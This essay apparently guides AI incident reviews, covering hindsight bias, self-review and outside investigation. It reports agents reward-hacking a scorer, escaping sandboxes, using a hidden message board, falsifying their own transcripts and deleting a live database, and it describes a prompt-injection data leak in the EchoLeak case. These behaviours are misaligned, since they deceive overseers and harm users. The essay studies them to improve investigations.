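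Professionals also judge decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. A company should therefore expect its senior engineers to judge the same release more harshly after a death than after a day of wrong refunds.

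### A warning that meant a 10% risk

Suppose a monitoring tool shows a particular warning before 50 of a company's 1,000 releases. Five of those 50 fail, as do 5 of the other 950.

| | Failed | Went well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| No warning | 5 | 945 | 950 |

If 5 of the 50 releases with a particular warning fail, a team that sees the warning before a release faces a 10% risk. After a failure, reviewers look through the company's past incidents and find the warning in 5 out of 10. They can correctly say that half the failures had the warning, but the team that approved the release needed to know what share of releases with the warning fail. The 45 releases that went well don't come to mind because they were never reviewed.

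Whether the team should have released depends on the losses from delay and from failure. Suppose holding the release back means a loss of 1 unit and prevents the failure, while a failure means a loss of 8. With a 0.10 probability of failure, the expected loss from releasing is 0.10 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so releasing was the better choice.

In Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. If the same happened here, odds of 1 to 9 would become 2 to 9, a remembered risk of about 18%. The expected cost of going ahead would then seem to be about 1.45, so a sound decision would look like a mistake even though the evidence had not changed. Outcome bias could make the team judge the decision even more harshly.

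The same calculation can also show that the people who approved the release made a bad decision. If a failure is 20 times as bad as a delay, going ahead is on average twice as bad as delaying, and ignoring the warning was a bad decision even on the 45 occasions when nothing went wrong.

### Why the causes should come first

There is a reasonable case for Gibbs's order. Saying what was good and bad gives a group a list of things to explain. People who have just talked about their feelings are probably judging already, and it may help to say those judgements aloud. His learners were also trying to improve their own performance, so their sense of what went badly was a natural place to start.

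Some evaluation comes before the review, because someone has already decided that the outcome was bad enough to need one. The team should establish at the start who was harmed and how badly. It should judge people's decisions only after it knows which ones contributed to the harm and what else people could have done. At Etsy, the shape of a zero caused a problem that colleagues were ready to blame on an engineer's inattention.

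The two stages also need different evidence. Analysis should use everything the team has learned since the incident, including the outcome, while judgments of a decision should use only the information available at the time. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can teach people about the risks of similar decisions later. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people's memories of their old estimates shifted towards the facts they had since learned, while their estimates for new cases improved. If a team separates the stages, it can learn from the failure without assuming that colleagues should have known the lesson in advance.

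This is an argument from indirect evidence. Nobody seems to have run the same incident review in both orders and compared the reports.

### Working out why an AI system failed

A team needs several possible causes before it settles on one, and the framework by Ezell and colleagues helps generate them. They apply it to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers found and reported it.

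| Where to look | Possible cause of EchoLeak | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The system as built | The software around the model did not filter out the hidden instructions or block the data on its way out | Documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences |
| The context | Copilot could read an inbox in which an attacker had placed a malicious request | The email and the model's full input |
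| The agent's handling of the task | The model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway | The reasoning trace and intermediate outputs |

The two possibilities in the last row might call for different repairs, but there was not enough public information to determine which one occurred. Ezell and colleagues call this category "cognitive errors", meaning observable flaws in what an agent does, without claiming that it has a human-like mind. For example, if a coding agent duplicates something because it overlooked the original, the team should check whether the original was in the agent's input. If it was, the agent had the information and failed to use it.

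Reviewers should label each proposed cause by how well the evidence supports it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification of AI failures that marks every cause as either "known" or "potential". A team can sometimes move a cause from "potential" to "known" by reconstructing the incident with and without it, as Wang and colleagues did for the deleted database at Replit.

Wu (2026) describes the most demanding procedure in *When Errors Become Narratives*. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant made up of about 40 scheduled jobs and several language models, and analysed 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which the system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. Under Wu's protocol, the investigator cannot make a fix before mapping the whole chain from the first event to what the user saw, reconstructing the timeline, and explaining why the failure happened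 when it did and not earlier.

The protocol also requires a root cause at three levels, which Wu calls the trigger, the amplifier and the concealer. In one incident, the trigger was a malformed character that broke a request to a language model overnight. The amplifier was a logging function that wrote the error messages into the same channel as the data, so the next model received errors where it expected notes. That model had instructions to find themes, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. The concealer was that the text read well and no test failed, and the user received it as a routine digest. The fix was a single redirection symbol that kept error messages out of the data.

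Repairing only the malformed character would have left the system to handle the next error the same way. Wu reports that every failure that recurred did so after a fix that addressed only the trigger. In another case, the developers made five "fixes" in a row to a problem that needed one file copied. Wu thinks this is a particular danger with AI coding assistants, which can match a symptom to a plausible fix very quickly.

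Wu's rule needs an exception for emergencies. A team can switch off a feature or restore an old version immediately, as long as it saves the evidence and doesn't assume that stopping the harm explains what caused it. The evidence for the protocol is limited. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, built the system, investigated its failures and classified them, with no independent check. They didn't compare these incidents with ones handled another way, so the results can't show that the protocol finds causes more accurately.

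The medical procedure by Mui and colleagues links four labels: the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care and the corrective action. In one of their illustrative cases, a patient's medication history is incomplete and a pill bottle suggests a daily dose of methotrexate, which is dangerous if someone takes a weekly dose every day. The AI relies on the bottle and recommends a refill. The corrective actions include an automatic check of the dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review.

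The chain is easy to follow and makes the team connect each remedy to a cause. But Mui and colleagues include "failure to recognize" the hazard in their label for the mechanism, which already implies a comparison between the AI's behaviour and a standard. This does little harm for a dosing error, where an accepted medical standard exists. A team analysing a disputed product decision should describe the mechanism neutrally ("the model repeated the dose on the bottle") and make the comparison in the next stage.

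### Keeping the outcome out of the verdict

Putting analysis first won't be enough, because the reviewers still know the outcome when they judge. Fischhoff's participants could not set it aside even when he asked them to. A thorough analysis might even make hindsight bias worse. For example, a clear diagram of how a release led to a failure can leave reviewers more certain that somebody should have foreseen it. Fischhoff suggests that people absorb an outcome into everything else they know about an event, and that working backwards from it hides the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. A commentary published with the reprint raises the possibility that the idea of a cause is itself partly a product of hindsight.

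A team therefore needs to rebuild the decision-time record, which should cover the following:

- the exact time of the decision, after which no evidence counts
- what the person had read or received, and separately, what they could have found with reasonable effort
- the options they had, including delay, and what each would have cost
- any estimate of the risk that someone wrote down
- how often similar warnings had come to nothing

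Each decision-maker needs a separate record of what they knew, because people in the same company know different things. Baron and Hershey explain that when a judge doesn't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a fair clue that the decision was bad. After a space shuttle accident, for example, it is reasonable to begin by suspecting a bad decision. The more complete the record, the less a judge can learn from the outcome. However, their participants had a complete record and still showed outcome bias, so the record can't be the only protection.

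Teams can make the record more reliable by starting it before anything goes wrong. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, tested whether giving a reason for an answer to a factual question affected how people later remembered that answer. Giving a reason strengthens memory of the original answer, which can reduce hindsight bias. A release form could ask for a rough probability of failure and a one-sentence explanation, so that reviewers can read the estimate instead of asking people to remember it.

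A company can also set criteria before a release, such as what error rate is acceptable and who must agree to an exception, so that reviewers can't later invent a standard that the decision happens to fail. The closest experimental support is indirect, because it didn't test written criteria. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which drawing people's attention to decision-makers' intentions before they evaluated the decisions reduced outcome bias. This suggests starting with what the person was trying to do. The criteria may also be poor, so the team has to judge them separately from the decision to follow them. If no criteria existed, the team should write some before it looks at the decision-time record, and the report should say that they were written after the decision.

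The evidence for considering alternatives is more direct. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probability they would have given it beforehand. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they were first made to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Reviewers can do something similar by writing down how the release might have gone well and which other failure looked just as likely on the day. Wu's question about why the failure happened now and not earlier may also help, because answering it reminds people that many of the same conditions had been present for weeks without causing harm.

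Hiding the outcome from the judges is the strongest measure, because an outcome they don't know can't influence them, even unconsciously. They can be told that the decision lies in the past, because Fischhoff reports that describing an event as past or future didn't change how likely people thought its outcomes were. An AI company could ask two engineers from another department to judge the decision from a file containing the decision-time record. Being asked to judge a release hints that it went wrong, so the company should also include several files from releases that went well.

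This works only if the file is fair. Whoever assembles it knows the outcome, and in Fischhoff's experiments that knowledge changed which details people thought relevant. Assembling the file by a rule, such as including everything the decision-maker received about the release in the previous week, is safer than selecting what seems important. Hiding the outcome is also impossible when the incident has been in the news. The experiments on outcome bias show that ratings differ between success and failure, but neither Baron and Hershey's bypass case nor Aiyer's replication included people who heard no outcome. They therefore don't show how far success or failure moves a rating from what it would have been if the outcome were unknown.

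For most incidents, a record from the time of the decision, criteria and a few written alternatives are probably enough. If the incident is serious or the decision is disputed, the people judging the decision should not know the outcome.

### The refund agent, judged on Thursday's evidence

The refund agent in the earlier example passed its test with three mistakes in 200 conversations, under the 2% limit, and was failing by the Saturday after its release. A judge can begin with the test, without knowing about Saturday. If an agent makes this mistake in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, its chance of passing is the chance of three or fewer mistakes in 200:

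P(pass) = Σ C(200, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0 to 3

An agent with a true rate of 3%, well over the limit, would pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass about 43% of the time. Anyone at the company could have calculated these probabilities before the release.

| Decision | What the decision-maker had | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on 200 conversations to enforce a 2% limit | The limit, the size of the test and a standard formula | Weak, because the test lets through too many agents that exceed the limit |
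| Telling only a colleague about the pattern in the three mistakes | A specific reason to expect more mistakes with real customers, and no official route for raising it | Open to argument, since she could have looked for the acting release manager but nothing told her to |
| Approving the release on Thursday | A form marked "pass", with no room for doubts | Reasonable on what the form showed |

A judgment belongs in the report only if it would have been the same had the weekend gone well. The criticism of the test meets this standard because 200 conversations were too few regardless of what happened on Saturday. "They rushed it out" should be included only if the record shows which step they skipped.

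The same check applies to Anthropic's verdict that lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort "was the wrong tradeoff". To call the decision wrong given the test results Anthropic had at the time, a reviewer would need to show that it had reason to think users would prefer the slower, more intelligent setting. Otherwise, the report should say that the choice turned out badly.

### What a blameless review evaluates

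Blameless reviews still evaluate both people and procedures. Google assumes that everyone acted rightly on what they knew, which is itself a favourable judgement of their conduct. Mui and colleagues want their reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", and each one ends with a corrective action, a person responsible for it and a deadline. Reviewers who conclude that the methotrexate case called for an automatic check are judging the existing safeguards inadequate.

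Moving attention from people to procedures is usually sensible. Fischhoff calls it unfair and self-defeating to castigate people for errors in a fallible system without trying to improve it. But hindsight can also distort judgements about procedures. Saying that there should obviously have been a check may be no fairer than saying that someone should obviously have known.

Wu tested this on the assistant's own safeguards. For each of the first 15 incidents, the investigators asked whether the automatic audit, as it stood then, could have caught the problem. It could not have fully caught any of them, but could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would have at least half blocked a repeat in 13 of the 15. A reviewer who saw only the improved audit could easily conclude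 that the original was careless. To show carelessness, the reviewer would need evidence that someone could reasonably have thought of the missing check beforehand.

Procedures also result from decisions. Someone at the refund company chose 200 conversations, and someone designed a form with no room for doubts. If reviewers blame only "the process", they leave those choices unexamined. They can judge each choice on the decision-time record and still recommend no punishment. The company should handle any evidence of deliberate misconduct in a separate procedure, so that people don't have to treat every question about a decision as the start of a disciplinary case.

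## Developers reviewing their own decisions

Whoever chose the refund company's test may well take part in reviewing that choice. This is self-review, in which people examine decisions they made or were responsible for. Most AI incident reviews involve some of it, because the people who understand a system best are usually those who built it.

Developers' knowledge is hard to replace. METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices to study the July break-in at Hugging Face, and they took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of some project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also had to ask OpenAI's researchers how the company had compiled the data it showed them, which an insider could have looked up.

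In a self-review, one person can be witness, analyst and judge. A release manager who reviews her own release remembers what happened, helps decide which causes the team should test, and then judges whether approving the release was reasonable. If she has forgotten a warning, she won't suggest testing whether it mattered, and she won't consider it when she judges her decision. Courts give these jobs to different people, partly so that they can catch each other's mistakes.

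### How honest people get it wrong

People tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on circumstances, and their memories can be biased in the same way. A release manager may sincerely recall that the test team called the results "fine" and forget that she had asked them to hurry.

The company also chooses which dates, systems and decisions the review covers. A review of a faulty release could be correct in every statement and still leave out the executives who set the launch date, while including the engineers who wrote the code.

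Shared assumptions are harder to notice. If everyone on a team believes that its test agents can't communicate with each other, nobody will look for messages between them, and a colleague from a neighboring team probably believes it too.

People may also give too much weight to a suggestion because of who made it. OHS Online's *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* describes an exercise in which 40 professional safety investigators led an imaginary inquiry into a fatal boat accident. Two officers who reported to them each proposed a next step. The steps were equally useful, and the organisers varied which officer proposed which, but 26 of the 40 chose the step proposed by the officer with an industry background. The investigators' colleagues with that background have a reputation for understanding how work is really done.

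If nobody had cared who made the suggestion, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so this is only a hint. The organisers had also predicted a different effect, that investigators would favour an officer with their own background. Still, both officers were junior to the person choosing, and a manager who decides on promotions presumably has more influence than they did.

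### What investigators already know

MacLean's research on workplace accidents offers good evidence about investigators who know the people and equipment involved. *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (MacLean, 2010) surveyed 169 Canadian investigators, most of whom worked in organisations that investigate their own accidents, usually through managers, supervisors or safety staff. Of the 153 who answered a question about prior knowledge, 70% usually knew the people involved and 76% knew the equipment. Most saw this as an advantage, and 86% of the full sample thought the best investigator was someone who knew at least something about the people, equipment or job.

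MacLean also asked them how this knowledge affected their work. They made 159 positive and 54 negative comments about collecting and interpreting information, but 12 positive and 39 negative comments about reaching decisions. This is odd, since a decision can hardly be better than the evidence behind it. MacLean suggests that investigators remember a bad conclusion because another accident follows, whereas a one-sided search for evidence seems to confirm what they already believed.

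She then tested the effect of prior knowledge. She had 153 students investigate an imaginary accident in which a truck tyre exploded while a worker was inflating it, injuring a bystander. All of them first read a safety report on the worker and another on the tyre. Some students read that the worker had a history of unsafe behaviour, while the others read that the tyre had a bad record instead. MacLean designed the case so that a fair reading of the evidence would hold the worker and the tyre equally responsible.

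Students who had read about an unsafe worker assigned him 58% of the cause and the tyre 32%. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre assigned it 48% and the worker 43%. All the students then received two more pieces of evidence, one pointing to the worker and one to the tyre, and on average they rated both as supporting the explanation they had already given. Afterwards, all but two students said the safety report had influenced them, and on balance they thought it had helped.

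#### An attempt to train the bias away

Half the students had also taken a short lesson on tunnel vision, the habit of looking for evidence that fits a favoured explanation and overlooking the rest. The lesson included examples from accident investigations, advice to consider alternative explanations and a final quiz. The other half watched a slide show of optical illusions.

The lesson made no difference to the students' first answers. By the end, it had helped those who had read about an unsafe worker to divide the cause more evenly. But students who had read about an unsafe tyre overcorrected and put too much of the blame on the worker. MacLean attributes this to students allowing for the obvious influence of the tyre report but not for a general tendency to blame people more readily than circumstances. The lesson made students ask for more information and feel less sure of their answers,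 but it didn't lead them to think of more explanations.

MacLean repeated the exercise with 39 professional investigators. There was reason to expect that experience wouldn't protect them from bias. She cites a study in which four of five fingerprint experts changed their answer when they re-examined prints they had once declared a match, after hearing that the prints came from a case of mistaken identification. In her own experiment, prior knowledge biased the professionals too, and she reports that the lesson reduced the bias. The result is encouraging but tentative, because the smallest group had only six people.

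A company that only warns its reviewers about bias could therefore shift the bias somewhere else. For example, a reviewer who is told not to assume "the model always does that" may try too hard to be fair to the model and end up blaming the engineer on duty.

#### The worker and the tyre again

In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) used the tyre accident to measure people's bias towards blaming a person. They gave professionals and students a summary that implicated the worker and the tyre equally, then combined the results with those of two earlier studies. Both groups blamed the worker more than the tyre, with a bias of 0.97 standard deviations among professionals and 0.32 among students. The professionals were confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective.

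An equal split is arguably only the researchers' idea of the right answer. Investigators who have seen many accidents caused by mistakes may be drawing on that experience when they suspect the worker. This could explain some of the gap, but the causes of other accidents don't establish what happened in this one. The result is also little evidence that professionals can tell when they are being objective.

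MacLean and Dror point out that blaming a worker can relieve a company of responsibility and liability. A company's own investigator may therefore have a reason to welcome the conclusion that the worker was at fault, which investigators already lean towards. In an AI incident, the equivalent of the worker might be the engineer who approved a change, the user who typed the request, or the agent itself. Concluding that "the model cheated" means blaming whoever was closest to the harm, much as concluding "engineer error" does. A team that stops there won't ask who set the task or gave the agent its access.

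### When the reviewer has a stake in the answer

MacLean's students had nothing to gain from blaming the worker. Auditors are closer to a developer's position, because a company pays the firm that checks its accounts. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had people assess a company's value on behalf of one side in a sale. Their valuations favoured that side, and so did their private estimates, even though they had clear incentives to be accurate. This suggests they believed their own biased figures.

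If the same is true of developers, asking them to be honest will achieve little, since they already think they are. Declaring a conflict of interest helps readers decide how far to trust the report, but it doesn't improve the judgement. Someone without a stake in the answer has to make the judgement, or at least check it.

### Which of these risks the stages can reduce

Separating the stages should help most when the problem is that people write their accounts after an explanation has been settled. If the release manager writes hers before then, she can't adjust it to fit the company's explanation. She can still remember the release in a way that flatters her, but her account will be on file with other people's accounts and the logs.

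Staging the debrief should also reduce deference to managers in the meeting, because junior staff write their accounts alone, before hearing the manager's version, and the facilitator can present disagreements without names. It can't help when an employee leaves out what the manager did because they expect the manager to read the account.

Separating facts from opinions will do less to correct biased explanations. In MacLean's experiment with Schael, people who did this first did not differ from those who didn't in the causes they thought likely. Organizing the evidence before anyone judges it is worthwhile, but the people judging it may still be biased.

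Separate accounts stop errors from spreading between colleagues, but they don't protect against assumptions that everyone already shared. If ten engineers wrongly believe that a test environment has no way out, all ten will write that in their locked accounts, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

A sequence of stages also cannot correct the choice of scope, because the team applies it only to what somebody has already decided to include. It may even increase legal pressure, because a court might order the company to hand over locked accounts, dated corrections and lists of rejected explanations.

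These are inferences from experiments on witnesses and investigators, most of whom had no decisions of their own to defend, so staging could have a smaller effect on real self-reviews.

### Two reports on the same break-in

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and METR each published a report on the break-in. METR's team included a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The reports aren't completely independent, because METR relied on OpenAI for data and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

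| | The developer's report | The outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, and mostly from 7 July |
| Main questions | How the break-in happened, how the company responded and what it will change | Which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid it |
| Left out | How well the company responds to alignment incidents, which it is reviewing separately | How the behaviour arose in training, the safeguards, and the company's own investigation and remedies |
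| Evidence quoted | A long dated list of events, some charts and hardly any of the agents' own words | Many of the agents' messages and extracts from their reasoning |
| Staff reasoning | Almost none | None about the company's decisions |
| Agents' motive | Mainly to cheat by finding solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Judgement of the company | Some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" | None on its safeguards or response, which were out of scope, but praise for its cooperation |
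| Admitted limits | Some results are preliminary, and work on the response process continues | Missing data, redactions, heavy reliance on AI for the analysis, and pressure to keep good relations with companies |

#### Decisions that neither report examines

Readers can't learn from either report whether OpenAI's staff acted reasonably. OpenAI left much of that question to a separate review, and METR had agreed not to look at it.

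OpenAI gives some of the facts. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, after agents caused an outage, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.

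OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or why information that responders had in June didn't reach those leaders. There could be good explanations. Perhaps similar alerts had always been harmless, or the staff believed that the agents couldn't get any further. A decision-time record for 27 June might clear the staff, because it would show what they had seen, what would have been lost by stopping the test and whether they had the authority to stop it.

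Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI quotes essentially no reasoning from its models or its employees. Mowshowitz's own account is that the team that saw the message board in late May decided not to interfere or tell anyone more senior. That may be right, but OpenAI's report establishes only that the team saw the board. When a company leaves out what its staff were thinking, critics will offer their own explanations, which will probably be less generous.

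#### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the break-in as a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. It says the agents wanted to find the solutions to their tasks online. METR agrees that they wanted to cheat, but thinks they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. Many agents were already sure that their tasks were impossible, and some had worked out how to produce the expected answer. They held back because they wrongly expected the transcript check.

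The difference matters for prevention. If the agents were looking for answers, the company should keep the answers out of their reach. If they were trying to fool a scorer because their tasks were impossible, it should also remove those tasks or let agents report them as impossible without penalty. OpenAI's report covers the impossible tasks at some length, so the two accounts are closer than their descriptions of motive suggest.

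Both also found that the agents were trying to deceive automated graders and rarely tried to deceive people. Their agreement is some evidence for this finding, although METR's result depends on the AI model that searched the transcripts.

#### Facts that don't seem to match

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found falsified entries in transcripts supplied by OpenAI. One of these statements may be wrong, or they may concern different logs or runs, since OpenAI makes its statement while discussing the models' behavior in both training and tests. Only someone with access to both sets of records could tell which explanation is right.

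The figures for impossible tasks also look inconsistent. METR cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. No model should have solved an impossible task, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. A likely explanation is that by "impossible" the designers meant impossible by the intended method. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so an agent could pass such a task another way.

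#### How each report judges the company

OpenAI says the incident resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". "Unexpected" is a claim about what particular people knew at the time, and OpenAI doesn't provide the evidence needed to check it. The company's leaders may well not have expected a break-in, despite the signs in May and June.

OpenAI also writes that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company expanded the system after learning what to look for, and a known incident is easier to catch than a new one. The company also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour. METR didn't assess this, but thought some of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

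METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. METR admits that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, citing intellectual property. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

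#### Why the differences don't prove bias

Some of the facts most embarrassing to OpenAI, including the advice of 27 June, come from OpenAI's own report, so the comparison is not simply between a frank outsider and a guarded company. The report also covers the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems and how training had rewarded some of their bad habits. METR couldn't have reported most of this, because it lay outside the agreed scope.

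The two organisations studied different questions and periods, using different data. OpenAI also had to describe security weaknesses without helping anyone to exploit them, which is an ordinary reason to leave things out. Testing for bias would require giving a company team and an outside team the same records and the same question, then comparing their answers with the evidence, which nobody did here.

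### Lawsuits and candour

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Claims about foreseeability are prone to hindsight bias. OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May and June is relevant to the state's claim, whether or not the state relies on the company's report.

The lawsuit came almost three months after the two reports, so it can't have influenced them, though the prospect of one might have. OpenAI says its response involved outside lawyers and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often hire experts through their lawyers so they can argue in court that the experts' work is confidential. OpenAI doesn't say this was its reason, and it did publish a detailed account.

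Legal risk probably does the most damage to the evidence that reviewers need most. A statement such as "I saw the alert and assumed it was harmless" is very useful to a review team trying to understand how an incident developed, but it is also especially useful to an opposing lawyer. An engineer who realises this may write less or choose vaguer words, and a company's lawyers may advise leaving the statement out. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody sees what people would have written otherwise.

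A company that promises not to punish its staff for honest mistakes still can't guarantee that nobody will sue. Before asking for accounts, the facilitator should explain this and say whether the company's lawyers will read them.

Lawsuits can also bring out facts. A court can order a company to produce its messages and make its staff answer questions under oath, which no facilitator can do. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore make the first report less candid even if the case eventually produces a more complete record, and the lessons from that record may come years late.

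American law addresses this problem for aircraft accidents by barring people who sue for damages from using the national investigators' official accident report, with its conclusions about the probable cause, as evidence. They can still use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents would suit a staged review, because a court could still use the frozen timeline while the analysis and judgements had some protection. The people harmed couldn't use the company's own conclusions as evidence, so lawmakers would have to decide whether better reports justified that loss.

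### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facilitator | Deference, and awkward questions that colleagues avoid | A fee and a confidentiality agreement | The company still chooses the scope and the records |
| Separated roles | People judging their own decisions | More staff time, and more people than a small team may have | Everyone still shares an employer and many assumptions |
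| Outside access to raw records | Selective or incomplete evidence | Staff time, computing, and risks to privacy and security | The company may still limit the questions and redact the answers |
| Dissent annex | Disagreements that managers would smooth over | Little money, but some legal risk | Frightened people may not use it |
| Full outside investigation | Scope as well as evidence and judgement | Months of work by people with rare skills | Staff may be guarded, and the investigators can have biases too |

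At a minimum, a company should have the people who made an important decision give their accounts and answer questions, while others judge the decision and choose which causes to test. A company with six engineers can't do this alone, but it could exchange reviewers with another small company if both are willing to share their failures.

An outside facilitator costs little and can ask questions that the other participants are avoiding. But the company pays the facilitator and can hire someone more agreeable next time. A fixed contract covering several incidents would reduce the pressure to please the company.

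#### What more records changed

METR's experience is the best argument for giving outsiders the raw records. On its first visit, METR started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. It then tried to find the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three of those agents in its transcripts. A more careful search by OpenAI found six, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

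METR reported this as a limitation. OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without a fuller set of transcripts because assembling one would take time, but it later invited METR back and supplied about 1,200, chosen by a simple search. METR discovered only then that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had tried to hide this. Its staff had picked the earlier transcripts by looking for signs of the break-in, which was a sensible way to begin but was unlikely to uncover behavior nobody expected.

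The work took six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few companies could afford that for a routine failure. For smaller incidents, an outsider could take a random sample of the records and check whether the timeline accounts for their contents.

#### Dissent and full independence

A dissent annex is a section at the end of the report where anyone who took part can disagree with it. Managers may reply to a dissent but may not edit it. Similarly, countries that take part in an aviation accident investigation can have their comments attached to the final report if the investigators don't accept them. Dissent is riskier for an engineer than for a country. The company could let the facilitator submit it without a name, though in a small team everybody may guess who wrote it. Some people may therefore stay silent, so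 an empty annex is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

Only a full outside investigation prevents the company from choosing the scope. In OpenAI's case, outside investigators could have started in May, interviewed the on-call staff and traced the June warning to the point where it stopped. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them.

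Independence also depends on who can end the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that outside advisers would help with its review and that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee it. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is part of the organisation whose decisions are in question, though it may still have been a demanding overseer. METR was outside the organisation but needed an invitation each time. An investigator with a legal right to the records wouldn't depend on being invited back, although staff might speak less freely to such an investigator than they did to METR.

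For most incidents, separating roles and using a facilitator from outside the team are probably enough. When an incident has harmed people outside the company, or its senior leaders' decisions are in doubt, outsiders should have the raw records and a say in the review's scope. In every case, the report should state who set the dates and questions, who could remove text, and which decisions nobody examined.

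## Running the whole review and testing it

In an invented incident, a programmer at a furniture shop tells a coding agent at 14:02 on a Tuesday to clear out some old test tables. Four minutes later, the agent deletes the shop's live order database. The shop restores a backup by the evening but loses nine hours of orders. The day before, the agent's developer had released a version that skipped the confirmation prompt for "routine" commands. The developer has to decide how thoroughly to review the incident.

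### Which incidents deserve a full review

A full review with eight participants takes about 125 hours of staff time, based on the estimates in the schedule below. A large lab can do dozens of these a year. According to California's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Reviewing 80 incidents in full would take about 10,000 hours, or six people working full time for a year. Reviewing 2,000 would take nearly 150 people, so a lab that logs every small failure has to choose which ones to review in full.

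The law is a poor guide to that choice. Under the Californian definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most of the 80 incidents would presumably not have met that condition. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

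AI companies have no standard way to sort incidents either. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely used system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries record routinely. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A lab could give an incident a full review if any of the following is true:

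- Someone outside the company suffered serious or irreversible harm, or the law requires a report.
- Only luck prevented such harm.
- An agent got round a control or hid what it had done, even if no harm followed.
- The failure came back after a fix.
- Nobody can explain it after a day's work.

Other incidents that harmed a user get a short review of about five hours, with accounts from the two people closest to the failure, a timeline from the logs and a page on causes. The lab only counts the remaining incidents, but it should count them carefully, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. If the same failure occurs many times, the lab can review one case in full and use the others to estimate how often it happens.

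These rules will miss some important incidents, so the lab should also give short reviews to a random sample of those it would otherwise only count. If 2 out of 40 deserved a full review, the best estimate for the rest is 5%, but with such a small sample the true share could be from under 1% to about 17%.

The deleted database qualifies for a full review because the shop cannot recover the lost orders.

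### The schedule

Day 1 is the day the company learns of the incident. That was a Tuesday, so days 5, 6, 12 and 13 fall on weekends and have no scheduled work.

| Step | Who takes part | When, and time needed | Output | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
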